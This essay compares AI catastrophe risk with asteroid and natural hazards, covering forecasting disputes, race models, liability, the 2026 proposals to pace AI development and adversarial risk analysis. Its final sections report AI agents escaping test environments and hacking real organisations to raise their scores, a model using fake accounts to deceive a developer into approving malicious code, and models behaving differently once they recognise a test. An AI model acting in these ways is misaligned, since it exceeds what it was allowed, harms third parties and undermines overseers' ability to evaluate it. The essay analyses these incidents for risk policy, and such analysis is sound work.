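Ord, a co-author of that paper, has nevertheless estimated both kinds of risk. In *The Precipice*, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at about 1 in 1,000,000 from asteroids and comets, 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes, 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human goals, and 1 in 6 from all causes. His figure for natural causes is close to the lowest ceiling above, about 1 in 8,700 per century. Nothing comparable supports his figure for AI. Ord says he means only to show "the right order of magnitude", and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it reasonable to regard such estimates as partly guesswork.

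Asking more people doesn't remove the guesswork. In one survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% put the chance of human extinction or something equally bad from AI at 10% or more, depending on how the question was worded.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, was a more serious attempt. It brought together 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, and 80 experts, most of whom worked on particular risks. Participants made forecasts, exchanged arguments for months and could earn money for good reasoning. The tournament's report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), gives these median estimates for the period up to 2100, where a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years:

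| Event | Superforecasters | Experts on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of argument did little to narrow the gap. Estimates for small asteroid impacts also differ widely, so a factor of eight is not outrageous by comparison. But Cheng and Scolnic can list what would improve the asteroid estimates, such as better models of comets and more complete observations. It is much less clear what the superforecasters and experts could measure to help resolve their disagreement.

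### The missing reference class

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. A forecaster can estimate a probability from a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, as insurers do with storm records, or derive it from a well-tested theory. Asteroid forecasts can use both, since craters record past impacts and orbital mechanics predicts the paths of asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of an AI catastrophe have neither basis and so rest on personal judgement, which looks more exact than it is when written as a percentage.

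Established theory can help assess the risk of some human-made catastrophes, but AI researchers have no comparable theory. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded from established physics that there was no reasonable way it could. They gave no probability, but according to Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the chance had been above three in a million. Kent found no calculation that could have produced this number, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suspected that Compton had made it up.

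In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide a possible AI catastrophe into stages instead of calculating its overall chance. The stages include the initial failure, its spread, the failure to stop it and the failure to recover. They point out that evidence for one stage is not evidence for the others. The research institute RAND also declined to rank hazards by probability when it assessed AI and asteroids together for the US government.

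The usual reply is that governments still have to decide. A finance ministry that spends nothing on AI safety has in effect judged the risk too small to act on. Stating a rough estimate at least lets others dispute it. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest choosing policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, which is good advice where such policies exist.

How much the dispute matters depends on the decision. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI is nearly 4,000 times Ord's estimate for asteroids, so somebody who gives these judgements any weight can conclude that AI deserves more attention than asteroids without deciding between 0.38% and 10%. The choice matters more for a proposal to halt the training of more capable systems, because a halt would cost a great deal and might be justified at 10% but not at 0.38%. Rough estimates are least adequate for this kind of decision, even though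 it depends on them most.

Nobody can check forecasts of an AI catastrophe against past catastrophes, but forecasts of AI progress can be checked. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of the year, and models reached 94% by September.

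This is a good reason to trust the superforecasters' low estimates a bit less, at least where they depended on slow progress, but not much of a reason to adopt the experts' 3% instead. Revenue and test scores show how fast AI is advancing. The chance of a catastrophe also depends on whether developers can control what they build and whether anyone misuses it, so a forecaster could predict every benchmark correctly and still be badly wrong about extinction.

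### Is a risk acceptable if asteroids are worse?

People have also used the odds of an asteroid strike to decide how much human-made risk is tolerable. Around 2000, scientists debated whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might produce "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would set off a reaction consuming the planet. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think it would not. Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, also discussed what Kent calls the "asteroid test". Under this test, an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from large asteroids, which Kent puts at roughly 1 in a billion per year.

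Kent is not convinced that one risk, however unavoidable, justifies adding another that people could easily avoid. Everybody dies eventually, but an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not defend itself by saying that far more people die naturally. Besides, people may be able to prevent asteroid impacts. Kent accepts that many thoughtful people find some version of the test reasonable, and does not claim to have refuted it.

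Later research has exposed another weakness in Kent's threshold, which started from an estimate that a 10-kilometre asteroid hits Earth about once in 100 million years. *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts* (Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi, 2021) estimates only two to four such impacts per billion years. The test should therefore have become 2.5 to 5 times stricter, although nothing about the collider had changed. Almost nothing would pass the test if space agencies learned to deflect every large asteroid.

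Kent also shows how a tiny probability can sound safer than it is. One group of physicists calculated that the collider had less than a 1 in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth over ten years, and called this bound "safe and stringent". With 6 billion people then alive, a risk that high would mean an expected 120 deaths. Kent doubts that anyone would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The real risk may well have been zero, but he argues that an upper bound is reassuring only if people would accept a risk that high.

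All the published AI estimates above fail the asteroid test by a wide margin. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 per year, or about 50,000 times Kent's threshold. The risk may still be worth taking, because Kent allows that benefits can sometimes justify a risk. But even if a later estimate for AI is much lower, a comparison with asteroids won't be enough to show that the risk is acceptable.

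### When the forecast changes the risk

While the estimated odds of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth were rising, astronomers pointed some of the world's best telescopes at it. Their forecasts changed what people did but not the asteroid's orbit. A forecast could change the orbit only if it led someone to launch a spacecraft to deflect the asteroid, and astronomers could then calculate the new orbit and publish new odds.

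The people who read forecasts about AI include those who create the risk. After seeing a high estimate, a company may test its next model for longer, or a government may regulate it. A forecast that very powerful AI is coming soon may have the opposite effect, by attracting investors or convincing a company that it must build it before a less careful rival does. When OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in 2015, they wrote about how much damage AI could do if people built or used it badly. Worry about AI helped to create one of its leading developers. Nobody knows how often forecasts have these effects, or whether they raise or lower the risk overall.

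A little algebra shows the difficulty. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe would be 10% if nobody published a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast alarms people enough to remove half a point of risk. If the published forecast is q per cent, the actual risk is then

r = 10 − 0.5q

In an invented example, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% before any forecast is published, and each percentage point in the published forecast causes enough alarm to lower the risk by half a point. Publishing 10% would lower the risk to 5%, and publishing 5% would lower it only to 7.5%, so both forecasts would be wrong. The only forecast that would remain correct after publication is about 6.7%. If each point instead encouraged a race and raised the risk by half a point, the only correct forecast would be 20%. A real forecaster would have the same problem and would need to predict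 how companies and governments would react.

A forecast of AI catastrophe is also hard to judge afterwards. If someone publishes a 10% chance of catastrophe and none happens, the forecast may have been too high, it may have frightened people into preventing the catastrophe, or it may have been accurate, since a 10% chance means that catastrophe is unlikely. Astronomers rarely have this problem because they can compare an asteroid's predicted position with its actual position.

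Forecasters can avoid having to predict what people will do by making their estimates conditional. Climate scientists estimate how much warming would follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, and treat future emissions as a separate question. AI forecasters could likewise give one chance of catastrophe if companies continue at their present pace and another if governments slow them down. Both estimates would still depend on judgement, because nobody has measured how much the danger grows as models become more capable.

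## What changes when people create the hazard themselves?

The risk of an AI catastrophe is endogenous, meaning that it depends partly on what companies and governments decide to do. Economists have a theory of how people reduce risks, usually illustrated with losses such as house fires. In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, Ehrlich and Becker (1972) distinguished self-protection, which is spending that makes a loss less likely (such as rewiring a kitchen), from self-insurance, which is spending that makes it smaller (such as keeping a fire extinguisher by the stove). An ordinary policy is market insurance, which pays the owner after a fire but doesn't make the fire less likely or smaller.

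Suppose a household has a 10% chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 10. Halving either the chance or the size of the loss reduces the expected loss to 5. If both cost the same, a cautious household should prefer to halve the size, because it can then never lose more than 50.

That preference makes no sense when the loss is total. Savings and spare parts help people recover, but they are useless if nobody survives to use them. Money is a poor remedy even for losses well short of total, and Cook and Graham extended the theory to irreplaceable goods, which have no perfect substitute on the market. A refuge that kept some people alive would still count as self-insurance, so limiting the damage can still be worthwhile against extreme risks. But such measures have to prevent extinction, because they cannot compensate for it afterward.

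Deflecting an asteroid is self-protection, because it lowers the chance of an impact, while evacuating people is self-insurance, because it reduces the harm if an impact happens. AI developers could also lower the chance of a catastrophe by building less, or more slowly, but they usually have reasons not to.

### A race to build AI first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models one of those reasons. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, finishes first. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

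Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The researchers look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Take the case where no team knows anybody's skill, including its own. Suppose all n teams have chosen the same safety level, s, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to the team, since either AI would work with probability s. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/µ = 1/n, so

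s = µ/(e × n)

or complete safety if the result is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With e and µ both equal to 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With µ equal to 1, these are the chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
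|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes disaster less likely. It also helps if skill matters more, because teams then gain less by cutting corners on safety. When µ, which measures how much skill matters, is 2, two teams with full enmity and no knowledge of anyone's skill would take no risk. Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams take risks, and they seldom win against many competitors.

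The researchers were surprised to find that information is dangerous in their model. When everyone's skill is public, the size of the leading team's lead limits how safe it can be. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. Teams that know nothing about anyone's skill are always the safest. But knowing rivals' skill is not always riskier than knowing only one's own, as the last two columns show.

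These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one prize, one moment of decision and no government, and assumes that safety measures always slow development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks companies can also compete to be safe. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he accepts that commercial pressure also encourages carelessness. Futurism reports that his colleague Jared Kaplan described this pressure when Anthropic revised its safety policy, saying it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

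### Who pays for an accident?

A developer with no rivals can still take too much risk if most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a month of extra testing costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. The expected saving is $100 million, so the testing is worth the money. But if the developer would pay for only 5% of the damage, its own expected saving is $5 million, and it will skip the testing. Economists call the other 95% an externality, a cost that someone imposes on others without paying for it. The teams in the race model take risks even though a disaster is their worst possible outcome, and a company whose shareholders can lose only what they invested has less reason than those teams to be careful.

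Liability law tries to make the developer pay for the harm. A developer that had to cover all the damage would save $100 million by testing, so it would choose to test without any official telling it how. This is an advantage because developers know their own systems better than regulators do. But a company with $500 million can pay at most 5% of a $10 billion judgment. Victims may also struggle to prove which system harmed them, and no court would remain after an extinction.

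Governments therefore need tools that work before the largest harms occur. Under licensing, a company needs permission to train or sell a system. Auditors can check whether it took the precautions it promised, and a regulator can order a pause until it has. These measures also limit how much a company can skimp on safety to beat its rivals.

Rivals can also agree to slow down together. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might agree on common aims, share discoveries or merge, which would reduce enmity or the number of competitors. An agreement needs some way to detect cheating, but inspections could reveal to each company how advanced its rivals are, which in the model can increase the danger. Inspectors could perhaps report on a company's precautions and keep its progress confidential, but the two are hard to separate because the precautions a system needs depend on what it can do.

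Lawsuits, licensing and agreements between rivals work by changing the behaviour of the people who create a hazard, so none of them applies to an asteroid.

### The 2026 proposals to slow AI development

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

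A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and their companies endorsed the letter within hours (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's statement placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

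By September Amodei thought that point had come. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) were that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and that a more capable group of agents behaving like OpenAI's could cause a catastrophe. He had seen little use for a pause in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He argued that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk.

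Amodei's November essay contains an unusually clear statement of endogenous risk. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models. He proposes a law with five elements, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

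- They would assess the risks whenever they began to train a model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government or licensed testers could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with the access of an employee.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
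- Once a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds, the company could not train or deploy it without matching improvements in safety and security.

Anthropic itself adopted a weaker, 14-day version of the waiting period. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to copy it) and to improve its alignment. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" when US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The delay shows that competition does not rule out restraint. But it also fits the race model, since a team with a comfortable lead can take more safety precautions, and in September *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as currently winning.

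Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage recklessness, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei had compared outside evaluators at AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. In the newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a good objection to voluntary evaluators. The November plan would partly answer it by giving testers the power to block models, but a legislature would have to pass the plan first. Until then, Anthropic can drop its own measures, which Amodei calls experiments.

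Other critics suspect the motives behind the proposals. Fudan University (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed for a share sale. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the alarm a political ploy (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Commercial interest is a reason to check the companies' claims, but a company could want rules that burden its competitors and still be right that the technology is dangerous.

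Sacks also has a more substantial objection. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He opposed suspending competition law to let them form a "cartel", and wanted them to face product liability instead of an approval process. From 9 December 2026, EU law will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims of a defect will not have to prove carelessness.

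Sacks is right that companies allowed to coordinate on safety might also coordinate against their customers. But in the race model, a simple agreement is hard to keep because each company gains by carrying on while the others stop. If they can't make a binding agreement, somebody else has to set the limits. Liability alone would work best for harms that a company can afford to pay for, which excludes the ones that most worry the letter's signatories. A government could use both limits and liability. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September combined a legal duty of care with a power to block unsafe models. The same draft would have overridden state AI laws, whereas Amodei wants states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas.

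*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. Lifland therefore wants an early pause, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international deal. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because it would delay AI's benefits and authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree partly about how long safety research will take, which nobody knows, and about how much of the risk American law can address.

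### Which list-makers can influence the source?

A small country without a leading AI company can't license one or order it to pause. A household has even less influence, and an insurer may pay for damage from a system it has no say over. For them, the chance of an AI catastrophe is almost entirely outside their control, much like the chance of an asteroid impact. If they list the two together and concentrate on preparing for the consequences, they may be accurately recognizing how little they can do to prevent either.

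Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, make a similar point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. They argue that AGI is endogenous for civilisation as a whole, because it comes from human choices and amplifies existing conflicts. A particular company or state may still experience it as an outside, or exogenous, shock. They consider the exogenous view incomplete rather than mistaken, since the shock would not do so much damage without older weaknesses, such as poor coordination between governments.

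The distinction between levels is useful, but the paper defines exogenous shocks as ones that appear external to existing institutions. An AI-driven cyberattack could surprise the government that licensed the system, and so look external even though the government could have prevented it. An institution's control over the source of a hazard matters more for choosing measures than whether the hazard surprises it. The leading laboratories and the governments that regulate them have some of that control, even if an accident would shock them.

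The paper also attributes the danger to contradictions in humanity at large. That explanation fits some harms, but it spreads responsibility across everyone, and most people have no say in when a company trains its next AI model. In the race model, the incentives of just two teams are enough to produce a high risk.

Sornette and colleagues' evidence is mostly historical analogy. The stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms reacted to one another within milliseconds, is a fair example of speed and close connections making a system unstable, but it does not show that AGI would destabilize whole societies. Sornette and colleagues also expect a global transition around 2050, give or take 20 years, but they base this on long-term trends in population, economic growth and technology, which provide little evidence about AI in particular.

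The paper is more persuasive on remedies. It recommends liability, audits, limits on the speed of deployment and compulsory delays before irreversible decisions, and notes that companies in finance and aviation accept such constraints despite strong competition. It calls simply halting technological progress naive, but also recommends ways to pause deployment when risks to the whole system emerge. These positions are compatible, since stopping one product is much easier than stopping a technology. The paper does not explain who could make rival states observe a pause.

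That may be the most important gap for a small state. In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) apply Ehrlich and Becker's distinction between lowering the chance of a loss and reducing its size to whole countries. This helps show what a small state gives up by treating the chance of an AI catastrophe as fixed. Suppose 100 countries each have a 10% chance of losing 100, and each can spend 1 to lower everyone's chance by a tenth of a percentage point, perhaps by helping to enforce a treaty. A country that acted alone would reduce its own expected loss by only 0.1, so it would do better to buy backup generators. But if all 100 acted, the chance would drop to zero, and each would have spent 1 to avoid an expected loss of 10.

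Small states have little influence over an AI race, and few could pay for an asteroid deflection mission alone. But one space agency can deflect an asteroid for everyone, whereas slowing an AI race requires the competitors themselves to comply. A small state that treats the chance of an AI catastrophe as fixed is fairly accurate about its own influence, but if every small state does so, none of them will help enforce a treaty to slow the race.

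## What changes when the hazard can adapt to defences?

Licences and treaties can make an AI catastrophe less likely, but people and some AI systems may look for ways around them. A storm doesn't change in response to a sea wall. Risk analysts encountered this difference about twenty years ago, when the US government tried to assess terrorism with methods that worked for floods and reactor accidents.

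### How flood models fail against terrorists

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) prepares for both hurricanes and terrorist attacks. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), it used one formula very broadly for both:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

For a river flood, the threat is the yearly chance of a given flow, which hydrologists estimate from river records and traces of older floods in the landscape. Vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails at that flow, and consequence is the damage if it does. Suppose a severe flood has a 1% chance each year, the levee would fail in one such flood out of five, and the damage would be $1 billion. Multiplying these gives a risk of $2 million a year.

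The Council's committee considered DHS's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes close to the state of the art. Analysts had extensive data for them and could compare the models' predictions with what happened. Even mature risk estimates are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten, but their users know roughly how uncertain they are. The committee found none of DHS's other methods adequate to support decisions.

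Multiplying the three numbers works if they are independent, but terrorists make them depend on one another. For example, suppose guards leave a gate open on half of all days, chosen at random. An attack causes a loss of 100 if the gate is open and none if it is closed. Vandals who turn up at random on half of all days cause an average daily loss of 0.5 × 0.5 × 100, or 25. An attacker who watches the gate and comes only when it is open also turns up on half of all days, but causes an average daily loss of 50, even though multiplying the averages still gives 25.

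Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticises the formula for ignoring such correlations. The analyst could correct the figure by counting vulnerability only on the days when somebody attacks, which makes it 1. But that wouldn't show how much the guards would gain by closing the gate more often, because the attacker would then come on different days or go somewhere else. Cox recommends working out the attacker's best response to each defence, then choosing the defence that leaves the defender best off.

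The National Research Council had given DHS similar advice in 2008, after reviewing a computer model of bioterrorism that covered 28 biological agents. The model was an event tree, a diagram that branches at every step where things could go differently. Engineers use event trees for reactor accidents, where a valve either opens or sticks. DHS asked experts how likely terrorists were to make each choice, then treated the choices as random, like the valve. The 2008 committee objected that terrorists choose whatever they expect to work, so the model should calculate the probability of an attack instead of taking it as an input. The committee also found ordinary mathematical errors, and it advised DHS not to base decisions on the model until it had fixed these problems.

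The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes one replacement, which has three moves. First, the government makes investments that terrorists can see, such as buying a vaccine. The terrorists then pick the attack that would do the most damage despite those investments. Finally, the government limits the damage with what it has already bought, so it can hand out a vaccine only if it stocked one. Analysts look for the investments that minimise the damage from the terrorists' best attack.

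The 2010 committee wondered why DHS had ended up with unsuitable methods, and suggested that a department assembled from many older agencies might have become anchored to their models. If so, methods that suited one kind of hazard shaped how officials handled another, which is what critics of common hazard lists fear. But the committee did not try to prove this explanation, and some of the borrowed methods came from engineering, not from the study of natural disasters.

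### Dividing a budget between two sites

An adversary can change which defences are worth buying, even when the possible losses are the same. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) find that a defender facing chance should concentrate money where it prevents the most expected damage, while one facing an opponent should spend it to reduce the damage at whichever site would suffer most.

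Suppose a strike would cause a loss of 100 at one site and 60 at another, and the defender can reduce these losses by a total of 40. A natural hazard would hit the first site with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.9. An opponent would look at the defences and strike whichever site had the greater remaining loss.

| Defence | Expected loss from nature | Loss from an opponent |
|---|---|---|
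| None | 64 | 100 |
| All 40 at the first site | 60 | 60 |
| All 40 at the second site | 28 | 100 |
| 25 at the first, 15 at the second | 48 | 75 |

Against nature, the whole budget should go to the second site, because each unit of loss removed there saves 0.9 on average, compared with 0.1 at the first. Against the opponent, it should all go to the first site, because money spent on the second would be wasted when the opponent struck the first and caused the full loss of 100.

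The last row divides the budget in proportion to the possible losses. Golany and colleagues note that defenders commonly allocate money this way, although it is not the best policy against either nature or an opponent. In the example, it does much worse than the best choice in each column.

With a budget of 60, the defender would start to split the money between the sites. Spending 50 on the first and 10 on the second would leave a loss of 50 at each, so the opponent would gain nothing by choosing one over the other. Against a natural hazard, the defender should still spend all 60 on the second site.

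The opponent in this example knows everything and wants only to cause the largest loss. Real attackers may choose a target because it is famous or close to home, so a defender who prepares for the largest possible loss may protect the wrong place. The 2008 committee admitted that its three-move model was very conservative for the same reason.

### What attackers can learn

An attacker who reads an official ranking of likely attacks can make it wrong. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. The attacker chooses the third, so the attacks that the experts thought most likely never happen. If the attacker instead chose whichever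 attack the experts ranked as most likely to succeed, even a random ranking would come true.

Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, an attacker's plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B has a 60% chance, and a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 by preparing heavily for one plan, or to 200,000 by preparing less heavily for both. If the attacker can't learn anything more, the attacker's obvious choice is B. Preparing only for B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while preparing for both saves 480,000.

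But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, they would try A instead in the 40% of cases where it wouldn't. Preparing only for B still saves 540,000 lives, but preparing for both becomes the better choice, saving 576,000. The better defence depends on what the attacker can discover, which the defender may not know. Brown and Cox recommend considering every set of attack probabilities that fits the known facts, and choosing the defence whose worst expected result is least bad.

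They also argue, less convincingly, that better information for attackers can reduce the threat. An attacker who could check both plans would sometimes find that neither would work and give up, so the chance of an attack would fall from 100% to 72%. But every attack that went ahead would succeed, so the chance of a successful attack, before any defences, would rise from 60% to 72%.

### Trying harder

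Attackers can also respond to a stronger defence by putting more effort into the same target. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, illustrate this with a formula for the chance that an attack causes damage:

chance of damage = a / (10 × (a + d + c))

Here a is the attacker's effort, d is defence spending and c is the target's existing security. Effort is costly, and the attacker chooses the level that gives the best return.

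If a target has c equal to 1 and the damage is worth 500 units of effort to the attacker, then with no spending on defence the attacker's best effort is about 6.1 and the chance of damage is 8.6%. A defender who spent 11.5 and assumed that the attacker, like a storm, wouldn't respond would expect the chance to drop to 3.3%. But the attacker would do best by roughly doubling the effort to 12.5, so the chance would drop only to 5%. Beyond 11.5, further spending reduces the attacker's effort, and at 49 the attacker gives up. If the damage is worth only 25, any spending on defence reduces the attacker's effort, and the attacker gives up at 1.5.

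Zhuang and Bier say their model is for qualitative insight, because it is hard to measure what a target is worth to a terrorist. They conclude that defenders need to know how attackers would respond, as well as which targets they prefer. They also find that defenders should usually advertise their defences. A defender who moves openly can always choose the defences that would have been best in secret, and can sometimes do better by allowing for the attacker's reaction.

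Some institutions already treat deliberate harm differently from other hazards. For example, the UK government scores malicious threats over a shorter period than other risks, and insurers often handle terrorism separately from storms.

### People who misuse AI

Models of terrorism apply fairly directly to people who use AI to do harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and August 2026 the company disrupted attempts to use its Claude models for cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse and other harmful purposes, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

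People who run into those safeguards can try harder or go elsewhere, much like the attackers in Zhuang and Bier's model. A fraudster banned by one company can switch to another company's model, or download one and run it without supervision. A measure that looks effective to the company may therefore do little to protect the public. This is a reason to set some safety requirements across the industry, though they would not affect models people have already downloaded.

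It is also hard to tell whether safeguards are working. A company that catches fewer fraudsters may have deterred them, or it may have taught them to hide better. Astronomers have an easier job, because asteroids do not become harder to find when telescopes improve.

Red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to defeat the defences, is one way to find weaknesses before real attackers do. The 2008 committee recommended it to DHS, and AI companies use it too. The committee said that red teaming reveals vulnerabilities but doesn't directly show how to divide money between defences. It also depends on how well the people playing attackers can imagine what real ones would do.

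### AI systems as adversaries

An AI system could be an adversary because a defence is in the way of its task, even if it doesn't hate anyone. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment to get a higher score may be an example.

Anthropic then disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. It had found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what the models did. The search missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. It found no other cases as serious as these four.

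The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it connected to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, the company had blamed poor operational security, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

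These findings are only modest evidence that AI systems behave like adversaries. A driver who ignores a warning sign may crash through a barrier without having planned a way around it. A stronger barrier is the obvious remedy, but it is less reliable against somebody who studies it for gaps. Anthropic was also judging its own products, and one of those products did much of the reading. It has signed an agreement with METR, which evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation with wide access to transcripts and staff.

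A separate incident looks more adversarial. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test. The model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports. The requirement for the developer's approval was a defence, and the model tried to get past it by deceiving the developer.

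In all five cases the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds before release, so the incidents are good evidence of what such models may try, but not of how often they would try it in ordinary use.

### When a model recognises a test

Developers rely heavily on tests to find dangerous behaviour before they release a model. During 2025, developers and outside researchers reported that some models had written, in the reasoning they produce before answering, that they were probably being tested. By October 2026, this was making test results harder to interpret. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, the two explanations were better training and the models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

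A little arithmetic shows why test scores alone can't settle this. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share q of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of its tests, the testers will see it misbehave at a rate of

q × (1 − r)

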